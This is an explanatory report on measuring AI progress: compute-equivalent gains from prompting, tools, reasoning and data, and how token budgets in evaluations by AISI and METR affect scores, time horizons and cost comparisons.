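| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Tools | WebGPT | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| Choosing solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
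| Better data | Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | 10% | 1 |
| Better data | InstructGPT | Over 3,900 on following instructions, over 130 on some other tests, none on many | 0.31% | 1 |

The estimated gain for InstructGPT depends heavily on the test. A model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness and two tests of summarising, which gives a gain of more than 130-fold. On many other language tests, there was no gain. The 3,900-fold figure is based on raters' preferences, which OpenAI had trained the model to satisfy. It is also the product of two estimates. Imitating the contractors' answers helped more than a 30-fold increase in size, and reinforcement learning then helped more than a 130-fold increase. The largest model was only about 130 times the size of the smallest, so no direct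 comparison could have shown a 3,900-fold gain.

Some of the other figures are weaker than they look. WebGPT's figure of 13 does not measure what the browser added, because it compares models trained on more browsing examples with models trained on fewer, and all of them had the browser. Toolformer's figure of 20 comes from a comparison with a weak GPT-3 baseline.

Davidson and colleagues checked their figure of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so it scored lower than its compute should have allowed, and a smaller model could beat it more easily. They made a second estimate from Anthropic models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, which they expected to have less of this problem. The gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model did worse than the smaller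 one without worked steps, so the method gave a meaningless answer. The second estimate is not definitive, since it is based on a line fitted to only two model sizes and most of the tests involve little mathematics. Still, 9 is probably far too high as a general value for chain of thought.

Lower bounds understate the gain. But the estimates are also biased upward, because developers tend to publish tests on which their technique does well, and Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain when a test allowed several comparisons. They have little confidence in the individual figures but more in the overall finding that cheap techniques can match a tenfold to hundredfold increase in training compute. That finding seems fair for the tests in the survey, but the survey cannot show that it holds for AI work in general.

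The calculation isn't possible for many agents. A model that cannot act on a web page cannot book a flight, however much compute its developer uses for training, so C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead, but that leaves out the benefit of using an agent rather than the model alone.

### What the gain leaves out about cost

The compute-equivalent gain counts training compute but not the compute used to produce each answer. In the survey's maths example, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions, and a second model scored them and picked one. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, which gives a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26. But this method used 200 times as much compute per answer as having the small model answer once. The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size,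 so the two smaller models together used seven or eight times as much compute per answer as the large model.

Chain-of-thought prompting costs the user about as much per answer as a larger model would. It makes an answer up to 10 times as expensive, and the larger PaLM was about 9 times as expensive to run as the smaller one. The developer saves on training, which is a good bargain if it cannot afford the larger run. Tools and instruction tuning look better on cost per answer, since the survey puts their extra cost at or near zero.

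### Reasoning models

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models. They fitted a logistic curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used it to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it would need about 9 times the training compute of GPT-4o. They repeated this for other OpenAI reasoning models, for two mathematics tests, and for Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value near 10.

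The estimated gain of 10 from reasoning is large compared with most algorithmic improvements. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, used the same measure for improvements to pre-training and found that three of them together were worth about 3.5 times the compute on a small model. Josephson also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Ho and Berg think reasoning was plausibly a larger gain than the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Josephson credits the Transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Josephson measured the error in predicting ordinary text, while the estimate for reasoning comes from mathematics and science tests that suit reasoning models.

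The gains also differ between tests. On roughly 10% of benchmarks, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1. On most of the others, they scored more than five percentage points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget had a gain four times as high on a practice version of the AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning training works best on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and nearly all of the benchmarks are of this kind, so the share of real tasks with no gain is probably higher than 10%.

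The choice of models adds more uncertainty. Ho and Berg also treated GPT-4o as the base for o3, although OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. If the base was a better model than GPT-4o, some of the estimated gain came from the better base. The estimate can also be too low, because OpenAI's later models benefited from better training methods as well as more compute, and the fitted curve attributes both improvements to compute. The curve then overstates the effect of extra compute and understates how much is needed to match a reasoning model.

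DeepSeek's experiment has a known base model, but Ho and Berg had too few other DeepSeek models to fit a curve. DeepSeek had also trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, so even this pair does not compare a model with reasoning to one without it.

### Training or longer thinking?

Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking turned off. They found that the two contributed about equally. If the total gain were tenfold, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

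Toby Ord of the University of Oxford disputed the even split. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the split counts the benefit of those extra tokens as a benefit of training. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord used Epoch AI's data to estimate what the reasoning model would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. He credited training with the improvement up to that score and longer thinking with the rest.

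| Test | Points from training | Points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5, hard competition problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord is right that the comparison should hold the length of the answers fixed. However, the older model might have gained little from writing 30 times as much, since nobody had trained it to do so. Ord notes that the training taught the newer model to make use of long reasoning. Much of the gain requires both the training and the longer answers, so any division of the gain between them is partly a matter of convention.

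The division still matters for cost, because a developer pays for training once but for longer answers every time the model is used. On MATH Level 5, the longest reasoning made each use up to 30 times as expensive. Ord argues more broadly that further progress will come at ever higher cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objects in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that longer tasks naturally take more compute. It would attribute a gain to inference scaling only if the cost rose relative to what a person would charge for the same task. This is a reasonable point about agents that take on larger jobs, but it does less to weaken Ord's result here, because the test questions stayed the same while the answers got longer.

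The dispute also shows that compute is an awkward common unit for measuring gains, because a tenfold increase in one kind of compute can improve performance much more or less than a tenfold increase in another. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Compute-equivalent gains refer to training on general data, so a forecaster who applies them to a company's total spending on chips will get the wrong answer.

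### Can gains be multiplied?

Davidson and colleagues suspected that two techniques used together are usually worth less than the product of their separate gains, because techniques for the same task may fix the same mistakes. For example, a technique worth 5 times the compute and another worth 4 times would usually be worth less than 20 times together. The researchers had few studies that tested techniques both separately and together.

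Google's Minerva is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on cleaned scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues converted its gains into training compute by drawing a straight line through PaLM's scores. On GSM8K, the fine-tuning was equivalent to 5 times the compute, and majority voting among many of the model's answers raised this to 6. On MATH, a harder test, the fine-tuning was equivalent to 1,700 times the compute, and voting raised this about 700-fold, to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausibly high and attributed this to the straight-line fit. PaLM improved slowly on MATH with size, so they had to extend the line far beyond any real model to reach Minerva's score.

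Fang and colleagues have cleaner data. They tested voting and passage retrieval on MMLU using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

| Setup | Score | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 71.6% | 1 |
| With voting | 75.3% | 2.1 |
| With lookup | 77.7% | 3.6 |
| With both | 81.0% | 8.1 |

The combined gain was slightly larger than the product of the separate gains, which is about 7.5. In percentage points, however, the combination produced a rise of 9.4, slightly less than the sum of the separate rises, 3.7 and 6.1. The curve flattens near its ceiling of 94%, so each later point corresponds to a larger increase in compute. The same result can therefore show diminishing returns when measured in points but not when measured in compute. A further refinement of the method added only 1.1 points but raised the estimated gain from 8.1 to 11.1.

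Multiplication probably worked well here because lookup supplies facts, while voting reduces careless errors. Techniques that overlap should combine less well. For example, a prompt to think carefully should help less if the model already reasons at length. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers cannot check for such overlap. The figures may also come from different tests, in which case the product does not describe any actual model's score.

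### No single gain for a technique

A compute-equivalent gain depends on how a test is scored as well as on which test is used. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment on dividing a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning substantially raised the share of problems that models solved in one attempt. For the larger models, though, it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. The same training therefore has a large compute-equivalent gain by the first measure and a gain of about 1, or less, by the second. A customer who wants one reliable answer cares about the first measure, while a researcher who can check many candidate solutions may care more about the second.

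Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of open-weight models and estimated the best score that post-training could reach for a given amount of pre-training compute. Base models were already close to this limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it on difficult mathematics and instruction following. This pattern agrees with the contrast inside InstructGPT and holds across far more models than Davidson and colleagues had.

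Zhang and colleagues also found that base models with more training compute quite often score lower than ones with less. The third step of the method needs scores to rise steadily with compute, because otherwise several values of C′ can fit the same score. The best scores after post-training rise much more regularly, so it may be safer to compare good post-training with better post-training than to start from a raw base model.

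### Estimates from 2026

Better measurements of post-training are still scarce, mainly because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* listed three estimates: the survey by Davidson and colleagues, the analysis by Ho and Berg, and a figure of 3× per year from Anthropic, which called the figure informal and did not explain it.

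Forecasters more often estimate how much the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. They multiply the resulting efficiency gain by the actual training compute to get *effective compute*. In the February article, Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about 10-fold per year, counting post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute. The result depends heavily on how much weight each line gets.

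Unlike the one-time gains in this section, these yearly rates combine all of a year's improvements, including reasoning, better data and better model designs. A forecaster who starts from a rate of 10 per year and then multiplies by another 10 for reasoning counts reasoning twice.

Reasoning may, however, have brought more than a one-time gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of ability. On three of them, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, the pattern that fit best was a jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A compute-equivalent gain from early reasoning models like o1 captures the jump but not the faster trend. Developers also increased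 inference compute and reinforcement learning over the same few months, so forecasters cannot tell from these trends how much each contributed to the faster progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also changes the definition of the gain, treating it as a function of training compute, so a figure like 10 applies only at the scale where it was measured.

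## How much ability do tests miss when they limit computing at use?

A compute-equivalent gain compares test scores, and a test score depends on how long the tester lets the model work. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails it, even if it was on course to finish. Testers set limits because long runs cost money. These limits used to matter little because many earlier models lost track of their work and couldn't recover from mistakes, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A larger token budget therefore mostly raised the cost.

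### A curve instead of a score

Newer models' scores often keep rising as they use more tokens, so a single score no longer describes these models well. A METR (2026) review of ways to measure agents starts from a capability curve s(x), the score a model reaches after using an amount x of tokens, time or money. Any reasonable budget gives nearly the same result if the curve flattens early, but if it is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

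McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached a correct answer. The height of the curve at a given number of tokens is the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that these curves are roughly straight when tokens are plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of percentage points.

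A tester can use a computing budget for one long attempt or split it among many parallel ones. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if a task takes about 5 million tokens of continuous work, ten attempts of 1 million tokens will all fail, while one attempt of 10 million can succeed. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens a given task needs varies little between attempts, so short attempts are a poor substitute for a long one. Parallel attempts also help a user only if someone can tell which one is right.

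### The AISI study

The researchers ran three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The software summarised earlier work when the context window filled up. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was correct.

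The table shows the average gain when the token limit rises from the highest in common use to the study's own. The last two columns divide the study's limit in different ways, and the final one counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded.

| Test | Tasks | Usual limit | Study's limit | Gain in points | Solved, one long attempt | Solved, ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
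| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

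AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), published for the general public, gives more striking figures. It reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens produced gains of about 25% on the two software tests and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, though the upper limit for Humanity's Last Exam was 5 million. It doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes.

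The 22% is almost certainly a relative change. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain between 64,000 and 5 million tokens was 11.9 points. The curves can't fall, so the gain from 1 million tokens onwards can't be larger. On FrontierMath, the average score rose 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, from about 51% to 62.5%, a relative rise of 23%. A gain of 22 points would be possible only if AISI had averaged over a different set of models. The technical paper gives no software scores at 1 million tokens, but if the 25% is also relative, TerminalBench rose by about 13 points, from roughly 53% to 66%.

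The starting budget matters even more than the unit. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens misses a lot of ability on software tasks, but one who uses the highest common limits misses about one point or less. Common limits range from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

Ordinary users would also gain less than the averages suggest. The researchers gave full credit if any submission in an attempt was correct, even if the model later changed its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it wasn't. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so one task can move its result by several points.

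The clearest evidence of missed ability comes from cybersecurity, where AISI reused data from earlier tests. For around 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, models succeeded only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model completed all the steps with fewer than 30 million tokens. On this attack and a similar one against an industrial control system, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

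### Where more computing stops helping

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Yet when McFadyen and colleagues split the larger budget into ten attempts, the share of questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. The models also often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They could apparently write better answers than they settled on, but couldn't identify which were better.

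Part of that rise may come from the grading. The language model that graded HealthBench gave noisy scores, and the best of ten noisy scores tends to be too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that is true of an average, not a maximum.

According to AISI, the tests differ because extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. A programming agent can run its code and a hacking agent can try its exploit, so both can find mistakes and keep working. Progress between models shows a similar divide. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on tasks with automatic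 checks, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. These results don't show whether a larger computing budget would have helped with the open-ended tasks.

### Time horizons

A percentage on a benchmark says little about how demanding the tasks are. METR therefore reports a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first measures or estimates how long skilled people take on each task. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task of length t:

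p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on half of 8-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person. An 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a day, because METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly about software, and the people who set the times were new to each project.

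AISI calculated 80% horizons for its narrow cyber tasks. For the most capable models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. These figures can't be compared directly with METR's 50% horizons for software.

A fixed limit affects the longest tasks most, because they need the most tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would need, and found that the two rose together. The exact relationship is unclear. AISI gives an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI also describes the one-minute task as taking thousands of tokens and the hour-long task as taking millions,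 which suggests a larger increase.

The time a task takes people is also a rough guide to how many tokens an AI agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software tasks and found that 11% of those rated as taking people more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

### How the limit changes the trend

Using a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had earlier estimated that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate …* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger limit and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Progress over the past year was therefore faster than the older estimate even at the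 smaller limit, so the limit explains only part of the difference between the older estimate and the 40 to 50 days.

A horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about 24-fold in a year, but on a 60% steeper trend it grows about 158-fold. AISI's estimate covers a single year and only the leading models, so it is a weak basis for such a long projection.

The trend is steeper because newer models gained more from the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on six tests, including the cyber tasks. Newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six tests. They solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

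MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also reports that newer models can keep improving with larger budgets, but it found no consistent change in how much they gain per token. On this evidence, a forecaster can't measure the effect of a computing limit on one generation of models and apply the same correction to the next.

METR's trend should suffer less from this problem because METR tries to give each model enough tokens to reach its plateau, though it may not always succeed. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that some models' curves turned upward again at the end of METR's runs, which suggests that those models were still making progress.

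Other choices affect time horizons too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. AISI's token limit, by contrast, changed both the horizons and the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't mean each doubling is an equal advance.

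### When higher spending looks like a new ability

Suppose a tester reports a 2-hour horizon for a model limited to 2.5 million tokens. A year later, tokens are cheaper, companies let the same model use 50 million, and it completes 14-hour tasks. The sevenfold increase comes from the higher token limit, but it could be mistaken for the result of training a better model. Similarly, when a developer tests a new model with a larger token budget than the old one had, some of the improvement comes from the budget.

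Published results often don't include enough information to correct for this. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues examined that report scores on these tests, 42 gave no token limit. Measuring full curves also takes a lot of computing. One evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues describe needs five runs on each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 27 billion tokens in total. They could distinguish successive model generations from 20 runs of at most 1 million tokens each, but they found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would solve, which is what a forecaster interested in new uses of AI needs to know.

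### What an ability costs

An ability creates demand only if it is worth more than it costs. Suppose an agent completes a task 40% of the time with a budget of $2 per attempt and 60% of the time with a budget of $20. If a finished task is worth $50, the buyer gains an average of $18 per attempt with the $2 budget and $10 with the $20 budget. The buyer will choose the $2 budget, even though the agent would score higher on a test with the $20 budget. If the task is worth $500, the $20 budget is better, with an average gain of $280 instead of $198.

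METR (2026) tried to find the budget above which human labour is better value than AI agents. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR ran six agents, at a total cost of more than $10,000, and estimated that they were better value than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would not have changed the result much.

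Ord used METR's data on older models to estimate what an agent costs per hour of human work it replaces. Grok 4 cost about $0.40 at its most economical point and $13 near the limit of its ability. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 at its limit, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord concludes that practical use will increasingly lag behind the time-horizon trend.

These estimates are probably too high. The prices for OpenAI's models were approximations based on the expensive o1. Ord also divided the spending limit per task by the 50% horizon, but the limit has to cover the longest tasks a model solves, and most tasks cost less. Epoch AI adds that the price of a given level of ability falls rapidly after release, so people may later pay agents to do tasks that are too expensive today.

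## Are these gains independent of scale?

If elicitation gains do not depend on scale, AI systems could keep improving after developers stopped paying for larger initial training runs. Otherwise, a shortage of chips, energy or money would slow elicitation too. The answer depends partly on whether post-training only brings out ability that the base model already has, in which case the base model limits the gains. It also depends on whether the same technique produces larger gains on a larger or better base model.

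### What a model can do in 256 attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for new ability by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

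With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it shows whether the model can reach a right answer at all.

A model that is far ahead when each problem gets one attempt can fall behind when each gets many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while a trained model has a 90% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63% of the problems on average and the base model solves 5%. With 24 attempts, the base model is just ahead, at 71% to 70%, and with enough attempts it solves nearly all of them.

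Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In the researchers' own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

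A model with 256 attempts at a mathematics problem may guess the right answer. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model solved 25 of these, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one attempt. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

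These results support the idea that reasoning training removes a constraint. The base model could already solve the problems but rarely did, and training made the successful approaches common. The results also suggest that a lot of ability remains to be elicited. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's single-attempt accuracy stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A better algorithm could in principle close much of that gap without a larger base model.

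Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions beat its own base model at every k the researchers tested. It had gained new ability, but DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the gain still depended on a large model that another developer had trained.

### Longer reinforcement learning

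Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond what its base model could do. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025) by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The largest gains came on tasks where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, pass@k stayed level or fell, as in Yue and colleagues' study.

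*ProRL* is good evidence that the ceiling is not fixed, but its starting model was a distilled reasoning model, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already had some post-training, not to a raw base model. Also, a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of around 1%. In the formula that Li and Liu analyse, the 148-fold boost from the earlier example would raise that rate to 60% without creating anything new.

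The choice of training problems probably also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues, arguing that a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. A curriculum selects and orders the training problems so that the model can learn from easier ones before it attempts those it always fails. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), however, cites recent evidence that this kind of training mostly activates or rearranges abilities the base model already had.

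Both sides could be right about the runs they studied. Short training on familiar mathematics seems to make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while long training on unfamiliar puzzles can apparently produce solutions it would almost never have found before.

The distinction between eliciting an existing ability and adding a new one matters less for long tasks. Suppose a job has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It would finish the job about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model finishes the job 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but it finished the whole job so rarely that, for a customer, the trained model has a new ability.

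### Why a technique needs a capable model

A technique that only uncovers ability still requires the model to have some. Worked examples tripled the largest PaLM model's score on school-level word problems but slightly lowered the smallest model's score. Epoch AI's Anson Ho suspects that human feedback and reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, although researchers could have come up with both ideas when models were that size.

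Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work partly because base models had become good enough to succeed sometimes. Earlier models almost never earned a reward, so they had nothing to learn from.

A model trained with DeepSeek's algorithm learns nothing from a problem when all attempts in a group fail. With 16 attempts per problem, a base model with a 0.1% success rate would solve fewer than 2% of problems even once, while one with a 10% success rate would solve 81% at least once. The stronger model can therefore learn a lot from a training set that is nearly useless for the weaker one.

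The technique needs a capable base model, but not necessarily a large one. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that chain of thought produced gains only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. In 2025, Yue and colleagues studied 7-billion-parameter models that gained a great deal from reasoning training. By then, developers had learned to make small models more capable through better data and distillation.

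### Gains that grow with compute

Some improvements help at every scale, but help more as scale increases. The clearest measured example is model design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team at MIT, compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The team trained small models of both kinds with different amounts of compute and measured their errors in predicting text.

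For each design, the part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of compute: error = a · C^(−α) for the LSTM and b · C^(−β) for the Transformer. With equal exponents, the Transformer's advantage would be the same multiple of compute at every scale. In the experiments, β was larger, so the compute-equivalent gain grows with the Transformer's compute C:

gain ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

Epoch AI reports the advantage as 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. A revised version of the paper gives 7.9-fold and 29-fold.

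The many smaller improvements since 2017 depended much less on scale. When the researchers removed four of them from a modern Transformer, its error still fell with compute at almost the same rate. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, the researchers account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose value depends on compute: the move to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from developers using more compute with two old inventions, and efficiency gains would slow if compute stopped growing.

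Small developers would also have gained much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ calculations, the researchers put the total improvement at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

The weak point is the extrapolation from experiments that used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ calculations. Epoch AI objects that the results at 10²³ depend on extending the curves by five orders of magnitude. The researchers trained the LSTM with less than 10¹⁷, so its curve must be extended by at least six. Small errors grow over that range. If each tenfold increase in calculations multiplied the advantage by 2.2 instead of 2.6, the estimate at 10²³ would be about a third as large. The researchers also acknowledge that better tuning of the LSTM at each size could narrow the gap.

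These experiments are about pre-training, so they don't directly test prompts, tools or reasoning. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI points to a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. This suggests that some post-training methods also become more valuable with more compute, though here the compute is used for reinforcement learning rather than pre-training.

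### The case for better data

Models improved in the year to February 2026 even though, according to Epoch AI, training compute grew little. Compute-dependent designs don't explain this improvement, and Anson Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often artificial text aimed at the tasks they want models to do. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning.

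Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from newer data and newer model recipes separately. They trained new models on combinations of the leading public recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10¹⁹ calculations, newer data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times.

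This is one of the few experiments that vary data and model design independently, but it may exaggerate the role of data in the largest models. Poor text takes up some of a model's capacity, which reduces a small model's performance more because it has less capacity to spare. Patel and Han add that many design improvements are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at 10¹⁹ calculations can't detect.

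Gains from data are also linked to scale. Distillation lets a developer reach a known level of ability with little compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. But someone must first train the teacher, so distillation helps developers who are catching up more than it helps the leader. Filtering also has a limit, because most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same collection of web pages. They did not test whether synthetic data can extend that supply.

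### How fast does efficiency improve?

All these sources of progress contribute to the yearly rate of efficiency improvement that forecasters use to estimate effective compute. Epoch AI's review lists studies by Ho and colleagues, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by Aaron Scher of MIRI. The table shows their estimates alongside Anson Ho's best guess.

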